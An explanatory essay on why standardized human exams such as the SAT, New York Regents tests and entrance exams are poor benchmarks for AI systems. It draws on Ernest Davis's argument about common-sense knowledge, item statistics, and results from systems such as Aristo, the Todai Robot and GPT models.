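# Why standardized human exams are poor benchmarks for AI systems, and what evaluators should use instead

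## How a standardized exam measures a person

A standardized exam is a test that all candidates take under the same conditions and that examiners mark by the same rules, so that candidates' results can be compared. Examples are the SAT, which American teenagers take when they apply to college, New York State's Regents tests for schools, and the bar exam for lawyers. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also given such exams to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies that build language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, publish the scores as a sign of what their models can do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, argued that using exams this way is a mistake, because exam writers concentrate on what is hard for people, which is often not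 what is hard for machines. Davis accepted that a human student who does well has, fairly reliably, mastered the subject. The exams work on humans partly for statistical reasons and partly because of facts about human beings.

### A few dozen questions, a whole subject

The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a test as a procedure for obtaining and scoring "a systematic sample of a test taker's behavior in a specified domain". The questions or tasks in a test, called items, cover only a small part of the subject. In the SAT's math section, for example, a student has 70 minutes for 44 items, according to College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024). Four of those are new items being tried out, so the score is based on the other 40. From those answers, College Board draws a conclusion about the student's "math achievement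 relative to core college and career readiness requirements". That achievement is the construct, meaning the ability or trait that the test is meant to measure.

Exam writers can't draw questions at random from the whole of mathematics, so they can't justify their sample the way a polling firm does. They rely instead on the fact that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman, an early researcher on intelligence, noticed this pattern in children's school grades, and later researchers have found it in many cultures and populations, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts. Psychologists call it the positive manifold. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks it among the best-established findings in psychology, and it holds even between tests of quite different abilities.

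Researchers still dispute why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Spearman thought that a single general factor underlies all mental performance. A rival account, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces back to the 1910s and 1920s, holds that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and that this overlap alone makes the scores rise and fall together. An exam writer doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because a student who has solved ten assorted algebra problems can very probably solve an eleventh, whatever the cause.

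Single items are much less dependable. *g versus c* points out that correlation tables from a large archive of IQ tests often contain low, zero and even negative correlations between items. This is why the exam has forty questions. College Board also reports a student's performance in separate areas such as algebra or geometry, but some of these areas have as few as four items. It cautions against reading much into these results because a weak student can appear strong in a difficult area.

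### What it takes for a score to be valid

American testing has a common rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. NCME publishes it jointly with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association, as NCME's *Testing Standards* page explains. In its first chapter, *Validity*, the three bodies define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a particular use. They reject the phrase "the validity of the test" outright, since the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Their example is a math test that a school uses to decide who is ready for an advanced course. The decision is sound only if several separate claims are true:

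- The advanced course really does require certain skills.
- The test covers those skills.
- A student's result carries over to other suitable sets of items.
- Side matters, such as writing ability, have little effect on the score.
- The school has a sound way to measure success in the advanced course.
- Students with high scores do better in that course than students with low scores.

Strong evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. A school might show that its test covers the right skills and still not know whether high scorers do well later. The three bodies require a test's developer to supply evidence for the uses it intends, and anyone who wants to interpret the scores in a new way to supply evidence for that interpretation. An AI company that offers a model's SAT score as proof of mathematical understanding is interpreting the score in a new way, so it must supply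 the evidence.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. It can fail because the test leaves out part of the construct, as when a reading test contains only one kind of story. It can also fail because the score depends on something outside the construct, as when a student who is still learning English loses points on a math test because they don't understand the wording. A test can have either fault and still give consistent scores. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* compares such a test to a scale that is always 10% off, which gives consistent but wrong readings.

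Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test. The 2014 *Standards* avoid the term because they treat validity as a single concept supported by several kinds of evidence, but it is still a convenient name for what colleges and employers most want to know. Researchers study it by comparing people's scores with what they later do. College Board's *Results and Key Takeaways from the National SAT Validity Study* compares the SAT scores of more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges with their first-year grades and whether they returned for a second year.

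College Board, which makes the SAT, has an interest in showing that scores predict college performance, so work by others is stronger evidence. Friedman and colleagues (2025), as summarized by the Overdeck Family Foundation, studied the Ivy League and similarly selective colleges. Students with lower scores on the SAT or its competitor, the ACT, were more likely to struggle in their first year. High school grades had little predictive value by comparison. Students with a perfect 4.0 average in high school finished their first college year less than 0.1 grade points ahead of students with a 3.2. Students from different backgrounds who had the same test score also did about equally well on average. Researchers at Texas A&M compared three entrance exams for the state and ranked the SAT best at predicting college success, according to *SAT Ranked Best College Entrance Exam in Texas Study* (2026),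 a College Board press release. For people, then, there is real evidence that exam scores predict later performance, at least in college.

### Why easy items disappear

Exam writers try out new items on students and use two statistics to help decide which to keep. Item difficulty is the share of test takers who answer the item correctly, so a higher figure means an easier item. Item discrimination is how strongly success on the item correlates with success on the rest of the test.

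Suppose five students take a four-item math quiz. They add 2 and 3 in item 1, find a quarter of 60 in item 2, solve 3x − 4 = 11 in item 3, and find both solutions of x² = x + 6 in item 4. Each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer earns 0.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
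| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Eva | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty, p | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | |

The variance measures how far the marks on an item spread around their average. A share p of the students score 1 and the remaining 1 − p score 0, so the average mark is p. The squared distance from the average is (1 − p)² for a mark of 1 and p² for a mark of 0. Weighting each squared distance by its share of students and adding the results gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

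Multiplying an item's variance by 25, the square of the number of students, gives the number of pairs of students the item separates. Three students got item 3 right and two did not, so it separates 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten possible pairs. Item 4 also separates six pairs, item 2 separates four, and item 1, which all five students answered correctly, separates 5 × 0 = 0. If the teacher removes item 1, every total falls by one point and the gaps between students stay the same. The exam writer drops the item because it does not help rank the class.

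Item 1 has no discrimination either, because nobody got it wrong and there is no second group to compare. By contrast, the three students who solved item 3 average 2.67 points on the other items, against 1.5 for the two who failed it, and the correlation between item 3 and the rest of the quiz is about 0.76. Real items rarely correlate this strongly.

The expression p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the open textbook chapter *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)* recommends items of moderately varied difficulty with an average of 0.50. College Board gives each new SAT item to at least 1,000 students and flags it for review if more than 90% or fewer than 20% answer correctly, or if its discrimination is below 0.20. Staff then decide whether to keep a flagged item, though they would probably reject one as easy as 2 + 3.

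These figures describe the group of people tested as much as the question. If a sixth student joined the class who could solve x² = x + 6 but not 2 + 3, item 1 would have a variance of about 0.14 and would help distinguish between students. In practice there are no such students, and Davis's main objection to using exams on AI systems starts from this fact.

### From right answers to a percentile

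On the quiz, the score is the number of right answers. The SAT's scoring is more elaborate. For each multiple-choice item, College Board fits a curve that gives the probability of a right answer for a student of ability θ:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the ability level on which the curve is centered, so a larger b means a harder item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve climbs, and c is the chance that a student with no idea gets the item right. The values of a, b and c come from the answers of earlier students. For an item with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a reasonable value for a four-option item, a student at θ = −2 has about a 34% chance of answering correctly, one at θ = 0 has 62.5%, and one at θ = 2 has 91%. The student's estimated ability is the value of θ that makes their pattern of right and wrong answers most probable, and College Board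 converts it to the scale of 200 to 800.

A total SAT score of 1200 means little until it is compared with other people's scores. Its percentile depends on the norm group, the set of people used for that comparison. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* puts a 1200 at the 81st percentile among all American 11th and 12th graders, but at the 75th among recent graduates who took the SAT. The percentile is lower in the second group because people who take the SAT are somewhat stronger students than teenagers overall.

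### The constraints on exam writers

Practical demands shape an exam as well as statistics, and Davis lists several, starting with scale. Millions of students take these tests each year, so a machine, or a grader without much expertise, must be able to mark them. About three-quarters of the SAT's math items are multiple choice for this or similar reasons, and students type short answers to the rest. Davis, writing in 2014, also described exams taken without calculators or internet access.

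The exam must also be fair to a wide range of students. College Board sets only about 30% of its math items in a real-world context, keeps most of those to 50 words or fewer, and picks contexts that should be familiar to everyone. It also rejects groups of items on which students of equal ability but different backgrounds succeed at markedly different rates. Davis illustrates how hard fairness is to achieve with a practice question for the SAT physics test, in which a student dangles a ring from a chain in an airplane cabin. Davis wondered whether the question favored students who had flown.

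The exam also has to match what schools teach, which College Board checks by surveying teachers. It has to stay equally difficult from year to year and across the versions used in any one year, or a student could gain an advantage from the test date alone. Because the results matter so much to young people's futures, many critics examine the questions, and a good number of those critics are unfriendly.

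Davis lists these obligations to argue that people who test AI systems have none of them and needn't accept the limits that come with them. That is slightly too strong, since someone who wants to compare fifty models also needs cheap grading. But an AI researcher doesn't need a test to be fair to students who have never flown or to match the fourth-grade curriculum.

### What a benchmark is, and how a model sits an exam

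In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks need not resemble an exam. MNIST, an early benchmark, consists of images of handwritten digits, and a program's score is the share it labels correctly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that creators of such benchmarks used to call them "datasets" or "databases" for checking accuracy, while more recent papers describe benchmarks as measures of general intelligence or reasoning.

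MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic and professional fields, looks much more like an exam, but it lacks an exam's balance of subjects. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr and colleagues note, so law counts almost six times as much in a plain average over all questions. A benchmark also stays the same for years, whereas College Board keeps assembling new versions of the SAT and aims to show any one item to no more than 5% of test takers.

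An evaluator can easily turn an exam into a benchmark. A short program sends the model a question and its answer options, usually with an instruction such as "Reply with a single letter." If the question has a diagram, the model must accept images or someone must describe the diagram in words. The model answers in text and may write pages of working first. The program then finds the chosen letter and compares it with the key, the test maker's term for the correct option. The wrong options are called distractors, and on the SAT each one corresponds to a mistake that students commonly make.

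Essays have no answer key, so a person, or a second language model working from a scoring guide, has to grade them. The evaluator then adds up the marks and, for an exam like the SAT, can convert the total into a scaled score and look up the percentile. OpenAI did something similar in its 2023 report on the language model GPT-4, comparing the model's results on the SAT, the Graduate Record Examination and other exams with the distribution of human scores.

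## Why AI systems were given school and professional exams

People who build AI systems have long had trouble showing outsiders how good those systems are. If a team writes its own test questions, others may suspect that it chose ones its program could handle. Exams for people seemed to solve this problem, because people outside the team had written them and the public knew roughly what a pass meant. Programs were solving high school physics problems in the 1970s, and attempts at something closer to a whole exam began in the early 2000s.

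### A chemistry exam and a plan for the SAT

Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had three teams build programs to test how well computers could reason with textbook knowledge. The programs had to answer questions like those on the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high school students take to earn college credit. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes the program that did best. The team that built it spent about 28 person-months turning 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into rules that a computer could apply. Once Vulcan released the exam, the engineers had two weeks to translate every question from English into the program's formal language.

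The program earned 49% of the marks for correct answers and 36% for its explanations. The team estimated that 49% was equivalent to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for course credit at many good universities. The comparison is loose, because the exam covered only those 70 pages and Vulcan wrote imitation questions to avoid infringing copyright. The program also had odd gaps. It could work out what a chemical reaction would produce, but it couldn't explain how the two 3s in 3HNO₃ differ.

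In 2005 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, drew up a plan for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to have a computer program take the SAT. *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science*, to which DARPA's Ronald Brachman contributed, describes the plan. The program would have the same amount of time as students and run on a single laptop with no internet connection. The planners suggested a prize of $1 million for a program that reached the 50th percentile.

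They liked the SAT because it came with a clear scoring system and human scores for comparison. Its separate sections would show developers where a program was weak, and parents would want to know whether a computer could match their child. They thought the goal was achievable in 10 to 20 years, and they were right. Eighteen years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in math. They were too pessimistic about essays, which they expected to be beyond computers for another 20 years. GPT-4 got an average mark for its essays on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school.

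The planners had doubts too. They knew that people disputed how well the SAT predicted students' performance, and they had no data on how well it would predict computers' performance. They pointed out that real problems seldom come with a list of possible solutions that is certain to include the correct one. They also feared that a program might reach the 50th percentile through exceptional strength in one area, so they considered requiring a minimum score in each section.

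### The University of Tokyo project

Japan's National Institute of Informatics chose a harder exam in 2011. Its Todai Robot Project, named after the University of Tokyo's nickname, aimed to build a software-only system that would earn a high score on the national multiple-choice admissions test by 2016 and pass the university's own written exam by 2021.

Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's leaders, explained the choice in NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013). Like Davis, he observed that people and computers find different things difficult. Computers could already beat professionals at chess and the Japanese game shogi, but an entrance exam has less clearly defined rules than a game. Miyao also thought the exam was a realistic target because it requires less common sense than an elementary school exam.

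Tetsunari Inamura, a colleague on the project, gave an example from elementary school science. Someone sticks beans to a metal rod with butter and heats one end, and the student has to predict the order in which the beans fall off. Inamura expected that a program could pass the University of Tokyo's exam and still fail this question, so elementary school science would be the next, harder step for AI.

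In a mock version of the national test in 2016, the software scored 525 out of 950, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). That was above the national average, and Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017) reports that it beat four-fifths of the candidates. The score was high enough for many Japanese universities, but not for the University of Tokyo. The software's results had barely improved in a year, and in November 2016 the institute stopped trying to get it admitted there. Noriko Arai, a professor at the institute, told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require it to "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

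### Clark and Etzioni's case for exams

*My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) was the fullest defense of exams. It came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, which Paul Allen also founded. Peter Clark, who had worked on the chemistry program, led the institute's work on Aristo, a program that answers school science questions, and Oren Etzioni was the institute's chief executive. They wanted a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's.

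Clark and Etzioni wanted a test that was easy for researchers to obtain, understandable to the public and clearly scored. It also needed both easy and hard questions, so that researchers could make early progress and still have much left to do. New York's Regents science exam for fourth graders met these requirements. Some questions need only a simple fact, such as whether an iron nail conducts electricity better than a wax crayon. Others require several pieces of knowledge, such as whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race between fourth graders. A program that relies on which words often occur together gets this question wrong, because "grass" often appears with "race", and "gravel" with "graders", the machines that level roads. Clark and Etzioni argued that to answer reliably, a program has to know that skaters need a smooth surface and that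 blacktop is smooth.

This was also their answer to Davis's complaint that exams skip what everybody knows. They agreed that exams rarely ask about common knowledge directly, but thought that students need it to reach the answers. In another question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical one in a dark room, and the program has to say what the experiment tests. It can't do so reliably unless it knows that the plant by the window gets light and the other doesn't. Clark and Etzioni were less careful about the quality of the questions. They used one about a bicycle on a rough road that Davis had already criticized for bad physics.

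They also distrusted questions written by AI researchers, who might test only their own idea of common sense. Davis had helped create one such test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists mostly of pronoun puzzles. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the program must decide what "it" refers to. Because all the puzzles follow the same pattern, Clark and Etzioni feared that someone would build a program that could solve them and do little else. It is harder to build such a narrow program for an exam with many kinds of questions.

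Clark and Etzioni wanted exams to be one part of a larger set of tests, because exams leave out conversation and physical tasks. They did not claim that a computer that passed would be intelligent. Their case depends most on the claim that a program needs common sense to do well. They showed convincingly that a person would use common sense on these questions, but a program might find the answers in some other way.

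### What Aristo scored, and on which questions

Unlike the chemistry program, Aristo answered questions exactly as the exam writers had worded them. But the Allen Institute's main results cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

| Regents science exam | Aristo's score, 2016 | Aristo's score, 2019 | Share of the exam's questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th grade | 75% | 89.9% | about 45% |
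| 8th grade | 63% | 91.6% | about 25% |
| 12th grade | 41% | 83.5% | about 40% |

The team left out questions with diagrams and questions that ask students to write an answer. Scoring 91.6% on a quarter of the eighth-grade exam, with the rest left blank, means answering only about 23% of the whole exam correctly. Aristo did attempt some fourth-grade diagram questions. In MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015), Etzioni put its score on them at about 45%, compared with a pass mark of 65% for the whole exam. Clark and Etzioni wrote in 2016 that no system came close to passing a full fourth-grade exam.

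They had also argued that a search engine or simple word statistics would fail on many of the questions. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes how the institute tested this claim in a public contest on eighth-grade science. The winner, Chaim Linhart, answered 59.31% of 2,283 questions correctly. His program looked for each possible answer in study guides, textbooks and Wikipedia. He estimated that this search alone could reach 55%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The program gained a few more points from clues such as the length of the answers. All three prizewinners thought that a program would need to reason about science to score 80%.

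Aristo passed 90% three years later, mainly because its developers had added language models trained on large amounts of text. In 2014 Davis had expected that science exams would almost certainly require major advances in how computers represent knowledge and reason. Clark and Etzioni had written that it would be "a startling result" if existing techniques could pass the exams with enough data and computing power. The language models were new in 2018, but they learned from data much as Clark and Etzioni had in mind.

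The team then tested whether Aristo had the skills its score suggested by giving it simple puzzles of kinds it had never practiced. Aristo got 94% on puzzles that depended on the word "not", but only 6% on puzzles that required counting, far below what it would have scored by guessing. In one counting puzzle, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and then gets the milk, and Aristo had to say how many objects he was holding. Aristo could learn to solve such puzzles almost perfectly with practice, but nobody could have told from its exam results that it needed the practice.

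### From the bar exam to the Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made exams a standard way to advertise language models. It gave results for more than thirty tests, including AP exams, the GRE, sommelier exams and the bar exam. OpenAI placed the model at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. GPT-4 earned the top mark of 5 in AP biology but only a 2 in AP English literature. OpenAI wrote that it had not trained the model specifically for these exams, though some of the questions were in its training data. The lack of exam-specific training made the results more impressive than those of Aristo or the Todai Robot, which were built to answer exam questions.

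Other developers copied the format. Anthropic's 2024 report on its Claude 3 models included scores on the law school admission test, the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, the GRE and American math contests. As scores rose, developers turned to harder contests. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had answered every question correctly on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students.

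By 2026 developers rarely mentioned the SAT or the bar exam in their announcements, but they still reported results from math contests. The most famous is the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which high school students from around the world write proofs for six problems. Systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores in July 2026 (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, July 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores (NDTV, *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, July 2026).

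Outsiders still give school exams to new models. The Tokyo company LifePrompt had GPT-5.2 take the 2026 University of Tokyo exam, and teachers from a large exam-preparation school marked the written answers. The model scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, compared with 453 for the best human applicant, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). It got all 120 points in mathematics, up from 38 the year before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports. On Japan's national admissions test, ChatGPT went from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams*. When the leading models all score this high, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between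 them, which researchers call saturation.

### Davis's replies

Davis had considered four advantages of standardized exams in 2014 and thought most of them minor or illusory.

Exams already exist, so nobody has to write them. Davis called this the "argument from laziness" and gave it some credit, since good tests take a great deal of work. But researchers in language processing had learned that ready-made material doesn't spare them that work, and Davis could not imagine any of them proposing to judge programs by their SAT scores. OpenAI did so nine years later. The case against using old exams is even stronger today, because leading models have little left to gain on them and the supply was never as large as it seemed. Aristo's 2019 score for eighth grade, for example, came from just 119 questions. New exams have a benefit that Davis didn't consider. Each year's Olympiad or entrance exam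 supplies fresh questions at no cost to AI researchers, and a model that takes it promptly can't have seen them in training.

Another advantage is that outsiders write the exams. Davis conceded that AI researchers have a conflict of interest when they write their own tests, but expected this to do much less harm than testing machines with questions meant for people. The paper's appendix shows how an author's tastes can shape a test. Many of its sample questions for AI systems are about containers, because Davis was doing research on them, and none are about electric circuits, because circuits bored Davis, though Davis said the collection was not meant to be a benchmark. Davis's case for researcher-written tests is weaker now that companies use benchmark scores to sell their models and have far more to gain from a flattering test than academics did in 2014. Exams solve only part of this problem,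 because a company can still choose which exams to report.

Defenders also point out that experts have checked the exams and that there are detailed records of how people perform on them. But Davis had found faulty questions in the Regents tests and in an SAT practice book, so the checking was imperfect. Davis also saw little use in knowing which questions a 5-year-old or a 17-year-old can answer, because there is "no such thing as the mental age of an AI program". GPT-4's results support this, since it scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American math contest, but only 30 on the AMC 10, an easier contest for younger students. Still, Davis went too far in dismissing human results altogether, because they show how hard an exam is for people. Few readers could tell how difficult the Olympiad was without knowing that seven of the 666 contestants got perfect scores. Etzioni also wanted human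 results because he thought only questions written for people let researchers measure machines by human standards.

The advantage Davis took most seriously is that the public understands exams. Newspapers will report that a program has passed the SAT, but they have little interest in a researcher's homemade questions, especially if those look absurdly easy. The danger is that people will assume a program that passes the physics SAT understands physics as well as a high school senior does. Davis's example was a 2013 paper from the University of Illinois at Chicago, whose title said an AI system had the verbal IQ of a four-year-old. The researchers had given the verbal part of an IQ test for young children to ConceptNet 4, an MIT system that stores everyday facts, after converting the questions into a form it could process. Its overall score was average for a four-year-old. Davis replied that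 a four-year-old can chat, make up stories and learn language very quickly, and that ConceptNet could do none of this.

Several news sites repeated the claim, and *Computerworld* dropped the word "verbal" and called the system "as smart as a 4-year-old". The university had encouraged this with a press release in UIC Today, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*, but it also published much the same story there under the opposite headline, *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*. Both headlines had some basis in the results, which varied by type of question in a way the overall score didn't show. ConceptNet did very well on vocabulary and on spotting similarities, but Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said in a Gizmodo article that it did "dramatically worse than average" on questions that ask why.

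Davis's warning still holds, since a headline about a top score at the University of Tokyo can lead readers to the same mistake. Readers are better able to catch it now because anyone with a phone can ask ChatGPT their own questions, whereas in 2013 few people outside research had ever used ConceptNet.

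## Knowledge that exams leave out because every person has it

Because exam writers drop questions that everyone gets right, no exam asks whether a watermelon fits in a sandwich bag, whether you can see with your eyes closed, or what happens to a warm room when someone opens a window on a cold day. Davis described this as what "any fool knows" and built the central argument of the 2014 paper on it. The argument has three premises:

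- Exams test what people find hard about a subject and skip what everybody knows.
- A person who has mastered the hard material also knows the basics.
- A machine can master material that is hard for people without knowing the basics.

If all three are true, passing an exam doesn't show that a machine has the knowledge we would expect of a person who passed.

People mostly argue about the premise that a machine can be skilled at something hard and still lack knowledge that every person has. Davis imagined a program that could manipulate the equations of general relativity but did not know how things work in the ordinary world. Davis's later chapter for the OECD, *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, gives real examples from the AI of its time. A program that translated English into good French couldn't answer a single question in French. A champion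 Go program would be helpless on a board with 20 lines a side instead of 19, a change a beginner might not notice. A program that passed New York's eighth-grade science exam might be able to say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether you can fold a watermelon.

The chapter adds that exams never give marks for recognizing that you don't know an answer and saying so, though people and programs often need to do this at work.

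Even knowledge this trivial can matter. Nobody can follow a chemistry experiment without knowing that liquid pours from a test tube into a beaker, or that it spills if you hold the tube upside down over the table, and chemistry textbooks don't explain this. Davis analyzed short passages from a biology textbook and a description of a high school experiment, and found that they repeatedly relied on such knowledge.

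Clark and Etzioni reply that students need common sense to reach the answers even when no question asks about it. This argument is harder to dismiss, but Davis had anticipated it and judged that a program could pass with very little common sense. Who is right depends on how many exam questions need everyday knowledge, so Davis counted them in a test.

### A practice test for SAT physics

The real SAT physics exam wasn't available, so Davis used a 75-question sample test from a Kaplan preparation book. Davis classified every question by problem type, calculation, area of physics, geometry and use of real-world knowledge.

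In some ways the test suited AI research well. On 34 questions, students had to predict what would happen, and the rest involved tasks such as reading graphs, diagnosing faults and making plans. Only 13 questions needed arithmetic and 28 needed no calculation, so a program couldn't get far just by calculating. The test also had 28 questions that involved some geometric reasoning.

But only eight questions drew on real-world knowledge. Davis admitted to setting a high bar. A question about a car didn't count if "a mass" could replace the car, and neither did a question about the usual pulleys, blocks and strings of physics problems if they behaved in the standard way. A question in which the string's thickness mattered would have counted, but there weren't any.

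Most of the eight questions barely qualified. One asks which physical law describes how the "degree of disorder" of a gas changes as it escapes from a soft drink bottle. A student can match that phrase to the law of entropy without thinking about soft drinks. Two others depend on the phrase "out of the page", used for the direction of a magnetic field. A program would have great trouble working out this meaning from scratch, but the phrase is so common in exams that a programmer could build it in.

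The exception is the airplane problem, which Davis suspected would favor students who had flown. You are in a forward-facing seat on a plane with its wings level, the window shades closed and no noticeable vibration. You hang a ring from a necklace chain, and it points straight at the floor. The question is whether the plane could be standing still, moving at a constant velocity, speeding up or slowing down.

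The ring would swing toward the tail if the plane were speeding up and forward if it were slowing down. Since the ring hangs straight, the plane is either standing still or moving at a constant velocity. To work this out, a student has to know that the floor of a plane is parallel to its wings and that gravity pulls at right angles to level ground, neither of which the question mentions. The student also has to picture someone holding one end of a chain with a ring on the other. Davis found nothing close to this in the other 74 questions.

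By this count, a program with none of the everyday knowledge that Davis was looking for could still answer 67 of the 75 questions (89%). One person's classification of one practice test is limited evidence, and a lower bar would have produced a higher count. Still, it bears directly on the dispute with Clark and Etzioni, and it favors Davis, at least for high school physics.

Davis also wanted questions that combine different areas of physics and found just one. In it, two charged masses stay a fixed distance apart in empty space, so the electric force pushing them apart must balance the gravity pulling them together. The expected answer is that both charges are positive, but two negative charges would also repel each other, so the question is faulty.

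### Fourth-grade science and a meaningless forecast

By contrast, practically every question on New York's Regents science test for fourth graders involves real-world knowledge. In 2014, 23 of the 45 questions were on biology and covered quite basic facts about living things. Davis thought the gap was smaller here, though still present. The 13 physics questions were a weaker and rather random selection, including one on whether a black object gets hotter in the sun than a white one.

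Davis mainly complained about badly written questions. One from 2014 lists the noon temperature in a New York city on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asks students to predict the temperature on the fifth Wednesday. The expected answer is 54. But weather doesn't follow a number pattern, and a sensible person would say the temperature could easily be ten degrees higher or lower. Davis called the question "appalling" because it teaches children that schoolwork has nothing to do with the world they know.

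It is also a bad question for a machine. A program can get it right without knowing what a temperature is, using a single rule that continues any evenly spaced series of numbers ending in a blank. A program that notices the question makes no sense would be much harder to write, and it would lose the mark.

In a 2011 question, students had to explain why a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The expected answer is that the smooth road has less friction. But a bicycle needs friction to move at all, as anyone who has tried to ride on ice knows. Once the tire grips, more friction makes little difference, because the wheel rolls instead of sliding. Davis attributed the difficulty of riding on a rough road to too much up-and-down movement. A teacher might say that "friction" is a fair word for anything that slows a bicycle down, but a student who understands wheels still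 has more reason to doubt the expected answer than one who doesn't.

On questions like these, a developer who wants a higher score gains more by teaching a program what examiners expect than by teaching it how the world works. Davis compared this to Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. To handle the show's puns, its engineers gave it many techniques that had little to do with understanding language. The Regents tests also reuse very similar questions from year to year, so such tricks work more often. A couple of bad questions won't change a total score much, but evaluators can't tell from the total which marks a program earned by reasoning and which by learning what examiners expect.

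### SQUABU

*How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) proposed a two-level replacement called SQUABU (Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding). SQUABU-Basic tests knowledge that any ten-year-old in a developed country has and that schools don't teach because it is too obvious. SQUABU-HighSchool asks students who have taken high school physics to connect the science to ordinary life. Both are multiple choice, partly because that makes grading easy. Davis also worried that in a bigger task, such as controlling a robot, researchers would work on everything except common sense.

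Davis ruled out the kinds of questions that were already easy for computers. A program could find the word "erosion" by searching the web for its definition, look up whether squirrels have gills, or put numbers into a formula to find the current through a resistor. The questions in SQUABU-Basic fall into eight other types.

| Type | Example, reworded |
|---|---|
| Time | Sally's cow died yesterday. When will it be alive again? |
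| Sequences of unknown length | Did Mary's canary have any ancestors alive in 1750? |
| Impossible or pointless scenarios | Can you fold a watermelon? |
| Cause and effect | You tear a page out of one of two identical books. What happens to the other? |
| Places | Ed's mother was in Los Angeles and his father in Boston when Ed was born. Where was Ed born? |
| Combining facts | Bleach has spilled into George's milk. Can he drink it if he avoids swallowing the bleach? |
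| The human body | Can you see your hand if you hold it behind your head? |
| Groups of objects | You shake a closed jar of peanuts. Where are the peanuts now? |

The impossible scenarios depend on facts that nobody has bothered to write on the web, such as that watermelons don't fold, so a program can't look them up. Davis also included scenarios that are possible but pointless, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon, because developers would soon notice if the answer were always "impossible".

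One of the time questions is about a Virginia farmer, Malcolm Harrison, who died more than 200 years ago and had a dozen horses. The test taker has to choose whether all the horses are dead, most are dead, most are alive, or probably all are alive. A program could look up how long horses live, but it would still have to apply that fact. Harrison and his horses must have been alive at the same time for him to own them, so every horse was born before he died and would be more than 200 years old today. Horses rarely live past 40, so all of them are dead.

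Many of the high school questions describe an experiment and then change something. In one experiment, a chemist heats potassium chlorate in a glass test tube to produce oxygen. The oxygen passes through a bent tube and bubbles up into an upside-down beaker full of water, where it collects at the top. The chemist then raises or lowers the beaker until the water inside is level with the water outside, and measures the volume of gas.

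Davis asks what would change if the test tube, the bent tube and the beaker were made of stainless steel. He offers five answers: it would make no physical difference but nobody could see or measure the result, the reaction wouldn't happen, oxygen would seep through the steel, the beaker would break, or potassium chloride would build up in the beaker. Steel holds water and gas as well as glass does and survives the heat, so the oxygen would collect as before. Potassium chloride is a solid and would stay in the test tube. But the chemist has to see the water level inside the beaker to measure the result, and people can't see through steel, so the first answer is right. A textbook has no reason to explain this, because a student hardly has to think about it.

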